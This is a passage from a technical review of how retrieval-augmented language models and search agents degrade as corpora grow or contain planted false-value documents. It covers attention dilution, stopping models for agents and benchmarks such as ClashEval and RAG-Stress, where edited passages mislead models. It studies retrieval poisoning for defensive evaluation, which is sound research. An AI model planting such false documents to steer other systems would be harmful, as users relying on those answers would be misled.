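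Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced much of the problem to how models encode questions. They kept each model's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to compute the best possible vector for each question. Recall was at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets with these vectors, but rarely above 50% with the models' own question vectors. Further training helped little on new questions. On a set of datasets that require reasoning, one model's recall averaged 98% for the questions used in training and 25% for the others.

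They also proved that good question vectors can exist but be very hard to learn. In their constructed task, a small neural network could encode every question correctly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance.

Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed patterns of relevance for which a single vector per text must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while a modest number of vectors per text is enough.

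For a false-value document, a simpler limit matters more. If v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of the gold passage and the false one, then for any question vector q of length 1,

|q · v₁ − q · v₂| ≤ ‖v₁ − v₂‖

If the two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.995, their scores for any question can differ by at most 0.1.

### How passages compete for attention

When a search returns both passages, the language model has to choose between them. The model writes its answer one token at a time. Before each token, components called attention heads assign a score to every earlier token in the prompt, and a function called softmax converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. For items with scores z₁, z₂ and so on,

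share of item i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

More attention to one passage therefore means less for the others. Because attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, a passage that scores 1 point below another gets 37% as much attention, while one that scores 8 points below gets 0.03% as much.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the gold document scores 9, unrelated documents score 1 and confusable ones score 8. With 100 unrelated documents in the prompt, the gold document gets 97% of the attention. Replacing one unrelated document with a confusable one cuts that share to 71%. Replacing ten cuts it to 21% and replacing all 100 cuts it to 3%, so the first ten replacements cause about four-fifths of the loss.

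In general, if a proportion p of the distractors are confusable, the gold document's share is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the distractors' total weight relative to the gold document if all of them are unrelated, and b is their total weight, on the same scale, if all are confusable. The term c covers the question and instructions. Since b is larger than a, the share falls as p rises, and it falls fastest when p is small. The formula assumes that all passages of one kind get the same score and that scores stay fixed as the mixture changes. Applying it to answers also requires assuming that accuracy follows attention to the gold document.

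Gao and colleagues measured the scores in Llama-3.1-8B, using the small share of attention heads that respond most to the gold passage. They took confusable passages from a BM25 search of Wikipedia for the question and used GPT-4o-mini to remove any that contained the answer. The unrelated text was a few repeated filler sentences. The gold passage scored 7 to 10 points above the filler but only 2 to 3 points above the confusable passages. On average, a confusable token received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. The score gap between confusable passages and filler shrank from 8.0 points to 4.1 as confusable passages became more common, which makes the early loss of attention even steeper.

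Accuracy also fell early, though less abruptly. On 200 real Google queries, with prompts of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87.0% correctly when all the distractors were filler, 72.5% when a tenth were confusable, and 62.0% when all were. The first tenth, roughly 100 passages, accounted for 58% of the loss. Replacing only 1% of the filler, or about ten passages, lowered this model's accuracy by 1.5 points, but lowered that of the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B by 20.5 points. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, closer in length to the results of a few searches, making a tenth of the distractors confusable did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy. One or two passages on the right topic may therefore have little effect on a capable model's accuracy if they contain no rival answer.

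The researchers then tried to restore accuracy by shortening prompts from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. They removed confusable passages in one condition and random Wikipedia passages in the other. Accuracy rose about equally in both until prompts reached 47,000 tokens, so most of the gain came from the shorter prompt. Removing confusable passages did better only at the final step, 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the remaining distractors, compared with 97% in the other condition. Changing the softmax to concentrate attention on the highest scores lowered accuracy, probably because the model had not trained with that setting.

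### The highest-scoring distractor

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, consider the single most attractive distractor in the prompt. They assume that the gold item's score is at most γ and that the N distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They also assume that if the gold item's share of attention falls below a threshold ρ, the model's accuracy is no better than some baseline a₀. Then

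accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)^N, where b = γ + τ log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and τ is the softmax temperature, which controls how strongly attention is weighted towards high scores. A single distractor scoring above b pushes the gold item's share below ρ. The probability that all N distractors score below b is Φ(b/σ)^N, which is the retrieval formula with e = 1 − Φ(b/σ).

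If b is three standard deviations and the baseline is zero, accuracy cannot exceed 87% with 100 distractors or 26% with 1,000, and it is practically zero with 10,000. To keep accuracy steady as the number of distractors N increases, the gold item's score must grow roughly as σ√(2 log N). This is about 3.0σ for 100 distractors and 4.3σ for 10,000, so a modest increase in the gold item's score can offset a hundredfold increase in distractors.

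The researchers checked these assumptions in two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, by hiding a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 others. Attention to the other sentences did not follow a normal distribution in Gemma, and in both models the scores were not independent at N = 100. The highest scores were still usually close to the predicted size. But Gemma gave the right code in all 30 trials and still did so with 400 filler sentences, so the number of distractors alone did not reduce its accuracy over that range.

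They then fixed the total at 50 distractors and varied how many were decoys, which were copies of the true sentence with the number changed. They ran 15 trials at each decoy count. The last row below gives the expected accuracy of picking at random from the true sentence and the decoys.

| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 15 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
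| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Random choice would also produce the steep early fall that Ghaffari and colleagues cite as evidence that a few confusable decoys cause most of the loss in accuracy. Over the eight conditions with decoys, it would give about 21.5 correct answers in total, and Gemma gave 26. Nothing in the prompt marked one sentence as true, so the model could only guess, as with the two unsigned notes on the bolt's torque. The experiment therefore cannot show that competition for attention caused the errors. It is also imprecise, because with 15 trials per point, 10 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy from about 42% to 85%.

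A test of GPT-4o has a similar weakness. The researchers hid a fact and several decoys in passages from a novel. The model answered correctly in 10 of 10 trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in 8 of 10 trials each with 300, 500 and 1,000. Every wrong answer was a decoy value, but the drop from 10 correct answers to 8 could easily be chance.

Models were much more accurate when the prompt contained a way to identify the right record. In another experiment, each prompt held 300 records about characters from fiction, and the question named one character. In the hardest condition, every record had the same wording, such as "X's castle is Y", with a different name. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 89% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 97%, compared with 100% for both when the other records were unrelated. (About a third of the calls to Claude failed, so its figure is based on only 36 answers.) The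 other records in the hardest condition were near misses, each true of a different character. Almost 300 of them reduced these models' accuracy less than a single indistinguishable decoy reduced Gemma's, although the models differ too much in size for a direct comparison.

The theory also predicts a benefit from filtering the prompt, provided that the filter keeps the evidence. If it leaves K distractors and loses the evidence with probability η, the bound becomes

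accuracy ≤ η + a₀ + (1 − a₀) Φ(b/σ)^K

Ghaffari and colleagues tested this trade-off on 100 questions that each needed two documents. With every document in the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered 66% correctly at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000. At the longest length, giving it only the 16 documents that BM25 ranked highest raised the score to 59%, a small gain because BM25 left out at least one necessary document on 21% of the questions. On the other questions, filtering raised accuracy from 59.5% to 71%. Keeping 192 documents raised the overall score to 64%, but with only 100 questions, the 95% interval for the gain over the full prompt runs from 0 to 14 points.

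### How an agent can stop too soon

An agent that searches repeatedly has a chance to recover from a bad ranking, provided it keeps going. *DRNOISE* includes a model of an agent that has read a false claim, has not yet found anything that refutes it, and may stop and answer at any point. The model has four main quantities:

- m is the number of stages of evidence the agent must complete to refute the claim.
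- s is the highest probability that the agent stops at any one decision while the claim is still unrefuted.
- p is the lowest probability that another search completes at least one further stage.
- B is the number of searches the agent has left.

In the supplier task, refuting the claim about Orison Fabrication might take three stages. The agent would find Orison's code in the directory, then the schedule for one of its shipments, and then the record of that shipment's late arrival.

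Let r be the probability that the agent completes the refutation before it stops. The probability of giving the false answer is then

(1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

where δ₀ is the chance of a false answer without the refutation and δ₁ is the chance with it. The first term covers acquisition failure and the second covers use failure.

To find the lowest possible r, the proof considers an agent that completes at most one stage per search. At each step it continues and completes a stage with probability α = (1 − s)p, or continues without progress with probability β = (1 − s)(1 − p). To finish on search number t, it needs m successful searches, the last of them on search t, and t − m unsuccessful ones. These can occur in C(t − 1, m − 1) orders. Adding up all the possible finishing points gives

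r ≥ Σ C(t − 1, m − 1) αᵐ βᵗ⁻ᵐ, summed from t = m to t = B

If the agent never gives the false answer after finding the refutation, its probability of giving it cannot exceed 1 minus this sum.

Suppose s = 0.2, m = 3 and p = 1, and the agent has enough searches to finish. Because p = 1, every search makes progress, so the agent succeeds if it chooses to continue three times in a row, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. It stops at the first decision with probability 0.2, at the second with probability 0.16 and at the third with probability 0.128. In the worst case, it gives the false answer whenever it stops early, which is 48.8% of the time.

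*DRNOISE* describes an agent and a task that reach this figure exactly. The answer depends on a list of six numbers, and each search returns the next two. The false answer remains possible until the agent has seen all six. On the clean corpus, the agent always reads the whole list and answers correctly. On the noisy corpus, it first meets a document that states the false answer, and then has a 20% chance of stopping before each of the three searches and repeating that answer. It therefore gives the false answer 48.8% of the time, even though it answers correctly whenever it finishes the list.

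A larger search budget does not help once the agent has stopped. If p is 0.5 instead of 1, the worst-case rate is 70.7% with ten searches left and 70.4% with no limit. Reducing s helps far more. With no limit on searches, lowering s from 0.2 to 0.05 brings the worst case down to about 26%. Shorter refutations help too. For the bolt, finding the revision C torque table could be enough on its own. In that case m would be 1, and the worst case would be 20% with s = 0.2 and p = 1.

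Corpus size affects this model through p. If added documents push the decisive record down the rankings, each search is less likely to make progress, and the agent has more chances to stop. The agent doesn't need to search further for the false claim, because it has already read it. A larger corpus could therefore lead to more false answers even if it contained no more false documents.

The 48.8% figure is an attainable worst case for agents with those values of s, m and p, not a prediction of how often a real agent will fail. An agent that stopped just as often could do better by reporting that it had not confirmed the claim. An agent could also do worse than the bound if the conditions failed, for example if p were zero because the agent would never search for the shipping records that were in the corpus. The researchers did not measure s, m or p for any of the agents they tested. Doing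 so would require restarting an agent many times from the same point in a search, then counting how often it stopped and how often its next query brought it closer to a refutation.

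## Experiments that enlarge the corpus

The direct way to measure dilution is to add documents to the index while keeping the questions and gold documents the same. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) ran this experiment on the collection behind a chatbot at the Wyoming Department of Transportation. The collection includes design manuals, construction specifications, crash reports and annual reports.

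The researchers had 16 gold documents covering 32 questions. They started with an index of only those 16 and added randomly chosen documents until it held all 1,128. At each intermediate size, they made five random selections and averaged the results. The embedding model stayed the same, and every search returned ten passages.

| Documents | Passages | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
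| 16 | 10,052 | .831 | 1.000 |
| 54 | about 20,000 | .759 | .975 |
| 100 | about 44,000 | .672 | .938 |
| 200 | about 57,000 | .559 | .931 |
| 400 | about 86,000 | .472 | .906 |
| 700 | about 136,000 | .358 | .838 |
| 1,128 | 217,752 | .281 | .750 |

As the corpus grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, precision fell by 63% and recall by 23%. Recall fell less because one passage is enough to count a gold document as found, whereas precision counts all ten passages. In the full index, an average of 2.8 of the ten passages came from gold documents, and a quarter of the gold documents supplied none. With only 32 questions, the 95% interval for recall in the full index is about .60 to .90.

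These figures can overstate precision because a passage counts as relevant if it comes from the right document, even if it contains nothing about the answer. Ten passages from the revision C manual would give a precision of 1 even if none included the torque table. The researchers also did not test whether the chatbot's answers got worse as the index grew, so the table shows a decline in retrieval only.

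### Small categories in a large index

Subedi and colleagues also propose a measure of how often a search returns passages from the wrong part of a collection. For a question that belongs to a known category, such as design manuals, they define

δ = 1 − P(global) / P(scoped)

P(global) is the share of the top results that belong to the category when the search covers the whole corpus. P(scoped) is the same share when the search covers only that category, so it is about 1 by construction. A δ of 0.53 therefore means that about 53% of the top results in the whole-corpus search came from other categories.

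That was the average for questions about Wyoming's design manual, which supplies 1.6% of the passages. For the construction manual, which supplies 7.5%, δ was 0.10. Crash reports make up only 22 of the 1,128 documents but more than a third of the passages, so document counts are a poor guide to how much competition a question's gold passages face. One exception to the pattern is annual reports, which are also a small category but had a δ of 0.12, based on only four questions.

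To see whether Wyoming was unusual, the researchers collected documents from the transport departments of California, Colorado, Florida, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. They had no labelled questions for these documents, so they used every passage as a query and counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from another category. Across 65 categories in the seven agencies, passages in smaller categories had more neighbours from other categories, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between category size and outside neighbours. California seemed to be an exception, with a correlation of only −0.10, because it publishes its specifications as a few very large files. When the researchers used document sections as the categories, California's correlation was −0.85.

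Some of this correlation would appear even if neighbours were random. A category with 2% of the passages would then get 98% of its neighbours from other categories, and one with 35% would get 65%. The comparison shows that small categories are outnumbered in all seven collections, but only the Wyoming experiment tested what happens to one category as its corpus grows.

The measure also can't detect a false value. If someone files the false torque summary with the maintenance manuals, the summary belongs to the right category, so retrieving it lowers δ.

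### Restricting the search to one category

One way to keep other categories from crowding out the right passages is to search only the category that the question concerns. In Wyoming's own system, this raised precision at 10 from .77 to between .83 and .86, but no restricted system answered significantly more of the 200 test questions correctly. Searching the whole corpus gave 25.5% correct answers, and having a language model choose one category gave 24.1%. An agent that could call a separate search tool for each category reached 33.5%, but this gain was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the test with another model and one prompt for all systems, the agent scored 30.5% and the whole-corpus search 31.5%.

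One reason is that precision in this test counts passages from the right category, so restricting the search to that category raises precision almost automatically, even if the extra passages are no more useful than the ones they replace. Another reason is that the system can choose the wrong category, which can exclude the gold document. The keyword rules in Wyoming's system chose correctly for only 47.1% of the questions with labelled categories.

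The harm from wrong choices was clearer in a test that combined nine public sources, including emails, company filings and software bug reports. The questions did not name their source, and the model chose the right one only 33% of the time. Restricting the search cut correct answers from 78.2% to 56.4%. Another method raised them to 82.7% by searching both the few most likely categories and the whole corpus, then merging the rankings, so the gold document can still be found after a wrong choice.

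The average for Wyoming may also hide a benefit for some questions. Among 147 questions answered with and without the restriction, restricting helped more when the category was small, where other categories intrude most. The trend was significant with one combination of embedding and language model (p = 0.004) but not with another (p = 0.089).

### The number of distractors and their kind

In *FORMBENCH*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) tested far larger additions. Their corpus consists of passages from US patents on formulations such as coatings, cosmetics and drugs. A language model wrote each question from one passage, and only that passage counts as the correct result. The researchers varied the number of randomly chosen distractor passages from about 23,000 to about 749,000.

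They scored each ranking by nDCG at 10, which gives more credit when correct passages rank higher. When there is only one correct passage, the score is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if that passage is in the top ten, and 0 otherwise. First place scores 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29.

| Embedding model | 23,000 distractors | 749,000 distractors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-3.5 | .341 | .063 | 82% |
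| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | .497 | .235 | 53% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | .518 | .285 | 45% |
| Nomic Embed, trained on these patents | .718 | .462 | 36% |
| Qwen3-Embedding, trained on these patents | .746 | .512 | 31% |

All ten models tested got worse as the corpus grew, but at very different rates. Models trained to tell the correct passage from a chemically similar one declined the least. OpenAI's model and the untrained Qwen3 model performed almost equally well on the smaller corpus, so testing only at that size would have missed most of the difference between them.

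A second version of the corpus, with about a million passages, replaces the random distractors with passages from the same branch of chemistry as the correct one. Each of the four commercial models lost at least 95% of its score after this change. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, fell from .213 to .009, a much larger proportional loss than when the number of random distractors grew. The Qwen3 models lost far less. The untrained one fell from .265 to .232 and the trained one from .484 to .409, and both had lost more from the increase in random distractors. BM25 fell from .467 to .375.

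The researchers attribute the failure of OpenAI's model to its narrow range of similarity scores. The scores of its first and hundredth results differed by only 0.096 on average, compared with 0.177 to 0.206 for the trained models. This doesn't fully explain the failure, because a model can rank passages correctly even when their scores are very close.

BM25 also had an advantage because the questions shared words with the passages they came from, and real users' questions might share fewer. When GPT-4o reworded 1,500 questions to reduce the overlap, BM25's score fell by 77% and the trained Qwen3 model's by 48%.

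The labels exaggerate the harm to some extent. The language model that checked each question compared the correct passage with only two others. Among a million patent passages, others may answer the same question, but the test counts them as wrong. Such passages are especially likely in the same-chemistry corpus, which includes every other passage from the correct passage's own patent. The scores therefore measure how far one particular passage falls in the ranking, which can overstate the loss to someone who only wants the answer.

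### Why some search systems decline and others do not

Levy and colleagues enlarged a mixed corpus of biomedical, financial, scientific and general texts from 5,132 documents to 200,000. They added documents from the same sources and left out any that were relevant to a test question. They compared four complete search systems rather than single embedding models. The systems differed in how they split documents, retrieved passages and reordered the results.

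The nDCG of the two simplest systems fell steadily with the logarithm of corpus size, while that of the two more elaborate ones stayed roughly level. The researchers' standard system led at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one overtook it by 25,000 and scored 13.7% higher at 200,000. The researchers suggest that the more elaborate system held up because it kept more passages from each search, split documents at several levels and merged related passages afterwards. They ran each size three times with the same documents, so they did not measure how much the scores depend on which documents they added.

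In their account, the distractors dilute the gold passages. Dilution can be measured as the share of the corpus that is irrelevant, 1 − R/N, where R is the number of relevant documents and N the total. But if a question has ten relevant documents, this share rises only from 99.81% at 5,132 documents to 99.995% at 200,000. The share predicts the results of a search that picks documents at random. Such a search would be useless at either size, since ten picks would find an average of 0.02 relevant documents in the smaller corpus and 0.0005 in the larger one.

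The ratio R/N also changed by the same amount for all four systems, so it cannot explain why only two of them declined. When a search ranks documents, performance depends on how many distractors outrank the relevant ones. That number is eN in the earlier model, and it depends on the search system as well as on N.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *M-RAG*, also report that index design matters. They have a language model write a short search key for each piece of evidence, then match questions against these keys instead of ordinary passages. In their tests, this held up better than passage search as the set of candidate documents grew.

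In the study by Levy and colleagues, retrieval worsened as the corpus grew, but faithfulness, the share of each answer supported by the retrieved text, did not show a matching decline. It was highest at around 50,000 documents for three of the four systems, fell at 100,000 and rose again at 200,000. The researchers suggest that a larger corpus contains other documents with overlapping content, which can support an answer when the gold document is not retrieved. That may be true, but the overlapping documents could also repeat the same error.

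A missing gold document can also be hard to notice from the answers. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, had RAG systems answer each question five times and checked whether the answers agreed. When the system was wrong, all five answers agreed in 59% of cases with embedding search and 42% with a search that follows links between entities. In one of those cases, the question asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian structure. The search kept returning material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and the model gave his name all five times. The correct answer was Seti I. Repeating a question varies the model's wording, but the search often returns the same passages.

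### Agents in a corpus of one million documents

An agent might make up for a worse ranking by searching again. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) tests this with 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The researchers expanded that benchmark's corpus from about 100,000 documents to one million by adding long articles from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

The agent, RARG, uses an embedding model to rank the documents for a query and keeps the top 10,000. It then searches those documents for words or patterns, starting with the highest-ranked. One variant also shows the agent a few relevant paragraphs at the start, and a second variant does this and reorders the matching excerpts by relevance. With GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy fell from 80% to 78% for the basic agent, from 81% to 78% with the starting paragraphs, and from 84% to 79% with both additions. The comparison system, RISE-BM25,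 uses keyword search to select a set of documents for the agent to explore. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 69%.

Judging by the search logs, the trouble seems to have arisen in the agent's pattern searches. Enlarging the corpus barely affected the embedding search, whose ranked list of 10,000 documents contained 95% to 97% of the gold documents at both sizes. But the pattern searches reached a much smaller share of them in the larger corpus. Long articles contain many chance matches for any word, and the agent saw at most 30 matches per search. The researchers suggest that it may have concluded too early that no more evidence existed.

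This would be an acquisition failure, even though nobody had planted a false answer. It also fits the stopping model, in which a larger corpus does harm because each search is less likely to find something useful. The agents did little to compensate. The basic version averaged 31.8 tool calls per question in the larger corpus and 29.8 in the smaller one.

*A New Role for Relevance* reports that the developers of RISE had found that accuracy did not decrease as the corpus grew. The new result contradicts this, possibly because the added articles are long. Shorter documents would offer fewer chance matches.

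The evidence for this conflict is limited, though. The new test enlarged the corpus for RISE-BM25, a simplified version of RISE that doesn't add navigation aids to documents. The RISE developers reported the 77% at 100,000 documents, while the 69% comes from the new experiment, so differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the drop. The drops for the other agents were two to five questions out of 100, which could easily be chance.

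### When documents are nearly identical

The experiments so far needed thousands of added passages to cause serious trouble, but Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, caused it with 40 documents. They wrote ten groups of four documents, and those within a group differed only in a few details. One group reports trials of the cancer drug erlotinib, each with a different IC50, the concentration that blocks half of a target's activity. The IC50 is 10 nanomolar (nM) in a 2019 phase 1 trial, 20 nM in a 2020 phase 2 trial and 50 nM in a 2021 phase 3 trial.

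Documents in the same group had an average cosine similarity of 0.977. Embedding search ranked the correct document first 20% of the time, while picking at random from a group of four would succeed 25% of the time. The gap is too small to suggest that embeddings do worse than chance. If each document supplied one query, embedding search was right on 8 of 40, and guessing would average 10.

The same researchers enlarged a corpus of distinct facts about invented compounds, such as "Compound DRG-0042" and its effect on "Target TGT-017". A RAG system that retrieved five facts for each question answered every question correctly at every size from 10 facts to 10,000, though they asked only 10 to 30 questions at each size. An embedding search thus handled 10,000 facts with distinctive names but failed to rank four nearly identical documents. This fits the earlier argument that a copy of the gold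 passage with one figure changed has about an even chance of outranking the original in a corpus of any size.

A RAG system could still answer correctly despite the low score for first place. A search that returned five passages could include all four erlotinib documents, and the language model could then pick out the 2020 trial by its date. Zahn and Chana did not report how often their system gave the right answer on these groups. They found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes on a set of 1,000 very similar facts when its prompt contained all of them.

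They fixed this by checking for exact matches between key terms in the question and in the documents whenever the retrieved documents were very similar. This raised first-place precision from 20% to 100%. It worked because the erlotinib documents are near misses that differ in year and trial phase. Matching key terms would not separate the revision C manual from the false summary, because both name the same bolt and revision.

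The researchers also propose storing each fact in a database under a key made from its subject and property. In the corpus of invented compounds, every key had exactly one value. The bolt's key would have two, 24 Nm and 28 Nm, and the key alone provides no basis for choosing between them.

### When a larger corpus helps

In all the experiments that added distractors, the corpus contained the answer from the start. Real collections often lack the answer, in which case adding documents can help. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) divided 264 million English web pages into 12 parts of about 22 million each. They gave a RAG system one part, then two, and so on up to 12, and tested it on three sets of general-knowledge questions. The language model always received the eight best passages.

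Accuracy rose with corpus size. With one of the corpus's 12 parts, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gave an exactly matching answer to 28.5% of 1,769 real Google queries. Its score rose to 32.3% with two parts, 34.4% with five and 34.9% with all 12. With two parts, it beat a model twice its size that had only one (30.2%). For most models, the gain from each additional part was too small to distinguish from zero after the fourth or fifth, but small gains can still add up. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 22.8% with five parts to 25.1% with all 12.

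The researchers traced the improvement to coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the eight passages contained the correct answer. Coverage rose with corpus size, while the ratio of newly correct answers to coverage stayed about the same. The models were therefore no better at reading the passages. They simply received the answer more often. (Coverage counts any passage containing the answer's words, so for the bolt it would include a page that mentions 24 Nm for some other part.)

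This result is compatible with the Wyoming one, because the chance of retrieving an answer has two factors:

P(answer retrieved) = P(answer in corpus) × P(retrieved, given that it is there)

Suppose a small corpus contains the answers to 60% of questions and the search finds 90% of those answers, so it retrieves an answer for 54% of questions. If a larger corpus contains the answers to 90% of questions and the search finds 75% of them, it retrieves an answer for 67.5%. Users are better off with the larger corpus even though the search misses a larger share of the answers in it. In the Wyoming experiment, the corpus contained the answer to every question at every size, so adding documents could only make retrieval worse.

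The effect of enlarging the corpus also depends on the kind of question. One test question is which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". Many web pages contain the answer, so adding pages also adds gold documents. The torque for one bolt under revision C may appear in only one manual, and once the corpus includes that manual, almost every other document is a distractor. Ning and colleagues advise caution in applying their findings to company archives, whose contents are mostly absent from language models' training data.

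Adding web pages also adds wrong answers. The researchers did not count how many retrieved passages contained one, so their accuracy figures combine the benefit of extra correct pages with any harm from extra false ones.

### Which design answers which question

These experiments all concern larger or harder corpora, but they hold different things constant and so measure different effects.

| What the researchers change | What they keep the same | What the result measures |
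|---|---|---|
| Add documents that they count as distractors | Questions and gold documents | How far crowding harms retrieval |
| Add whatever a source supplies | Questions | The overall effect of a larger corpus on answers |
| Replace random distractors with similar ones | Questions, gold documents and approximate corpus size | The effect of the kind of distractor |
| Add one false-value document | Everything else | The effect of that document at one corpus size |

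The Wyoming study and the size tests by Venugopal and colleagues and by Levy and colleagues measure crowding. The study by Ning and colleagues measures the overall effect. None of the experiments that enlarged a corpus used the last design in the table, which is the only one that involves a false value. *DRNOISE* used it, but its background collection stayed at about 100,000 documents. These studies therefore cannot show whether the same false document misleads agents more often in a larger corpus.

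Answering that question requires running the same tasks with and without the false document at two or more corpus sizes. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks on a clean corpus of 10,000 documents and 50% once the false document is added, while on a corpus of a million documents it solves 70% without the false document and 30% with it. The false document lowers accuracy by 30 points in the small corpus and 40 in the large one. Without the clean runs, a researcher would see accuracy fall from 50% to 30% and might blame the false document for all 20 points, when half of that loss occurs without it.

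Experimenters also need to decide how many false documents to include. Keeping just one while adding more background documents isolates the effect of crowding. Adding false documents in proportion to the rest would be closer to how a real archive grows, but it would mix the effects of crowding and repetition.

Such a test would have to be larger than most described here. With 100 tasks, each of the two drops would have a standard error of about 5 points. If the drops were independent, the 95% interval around the 10-point difference between them would extend about 14 points either way and include zero. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either way would take about 200 tasks, each run four times.

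## Experiments that hand a model conflicting passages

Two agents that search for themselves rarely read the same documents, so their answers may differ because of what each one found. Researchers can rule this out by skipping the search and putting chosen passages in the prompt. Every model then has the same evidence, so a wrong answer must come from how the model read the passages or chose between them.

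Some of these experiments give the model a single false passage, which only the model's memory contradicts. Others give it true and false passages together, which is closer to the situation of the mechanic who has both the revision C manual and the false summary.

### One false document against memory

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that gave the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by varying amounts. They multiplied doses and other figures by ten factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from plausible to absurd, such as "Rob Greene" or "Blob Lawnface" for "Bob Green".

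When GPT-4o had answered correctly from memory, it switched to the document's false answer 60.8% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time, and the other four models ranged from 40% to 63%. A model could score perfectly on this measure by ignoring every document, so the researchers also looked at cases where the document was right and the model's answer from memory was wrong. Claude Opus and GPT-4o both switched to the document's answer in about 90% of these cases, so Opus resisted false documents better without using correct ones less.

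The model accepted a document's value less often the further it was from the model's own answer. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory. It accepted documents that gave 30 mg and 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The false torque of 28 Nm is only about 1.17 times the correct 24 Nm, so a model that checked it against its own answer would probably accept it.

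Models were also less likely to follow a document when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave its answer before seeing the document. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points. Even at the steepest slope, that share would differ by only 45 points between zero confidence and complete certainty.

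The researchers also gave two of the models four more documents on the same subject. GPT-4o's rate of accepting the false answer fell from 58% to 38%. Claude Opus's rate fell only from 29% to 24%, and its use of correct documents fell from 90% to 78%. The added documents may have helped by making the false document less prominent, but some may also have contained the correct answer.

A language model generated the questions, and the reference answers are not entirely reliable. One printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 km/h.

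### Fifteen systems and two instructions

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models and varied the instructions. They tested seven large models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four agents trained to search. They turned off live search and gave every system fixed passages with one assertion edited to support a false answer.

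One instruction told the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they seemed mistaken. The other told it to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts. In one case, Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. After reading a passage edited to support "Uncharted", it kept its answer when told to prefer its own knowledge, but switched to "Uncharted" when told to prioritize the documents.

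The researchers also moved the edited sentence to the beginning, middle or end of its passage. The table shows the misleading rate averaged over those three positions. Each cell gives the rate under the documents-first instruction, then the rate under the own-knowledge instruction.

| Questions | Large models | Small open models | Search-trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 22% / 10% | 37% / 25% | 48% / 38% |
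| HotpotQA (needs several facts) | 26% / 12% | 43% / 25% | 50% / 40% |
| SearchQA (quiz-show clues) | 19% / 9% | 35% / 23% | 46% / 35% |
| MedQA (English medical exams) | 24% / 11% | 40% / 23% | 50% / 40% |

Telling the model to put documents first raised the misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on the first three question sets, averaged over all fifteen systems. An increase was expected, since the instruction asks for this behaviour. But the instruction helped little when the passages were accurate, because the choice of instruction changed each group's average accuracy on those three sets by less than 2 points.

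In a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B 500 TriviaQA questions with edited and unedited passages. The documents-first instruction raised Llama's misleading rate from 50.5% to 64.5% and Qwen's from 54.2% to 63.8%. With unedited passages, the models gave the planted answers at most 0.3% of the time, so the edits caused these errors. On questions the models had originally got wrong, the unedited passages led to the correct answer 70% to 73% of the time under either instruction.

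These misleading rates are far above the same two models' averages in the main test, which were 38% for Llama and 33% for Qwen on TriviaQA with the documents-first instruction. The smaller experiment used different questions and passages, and compressed versions of the models. A misleading rate therefore depends on the questions and edits as much as on the model. GPT-5.6's rate of about 20% on TriviaQA is a third of what GPT-4o scored in *ClashEval*, but the tests differ too much for this to measure progress between the two models.

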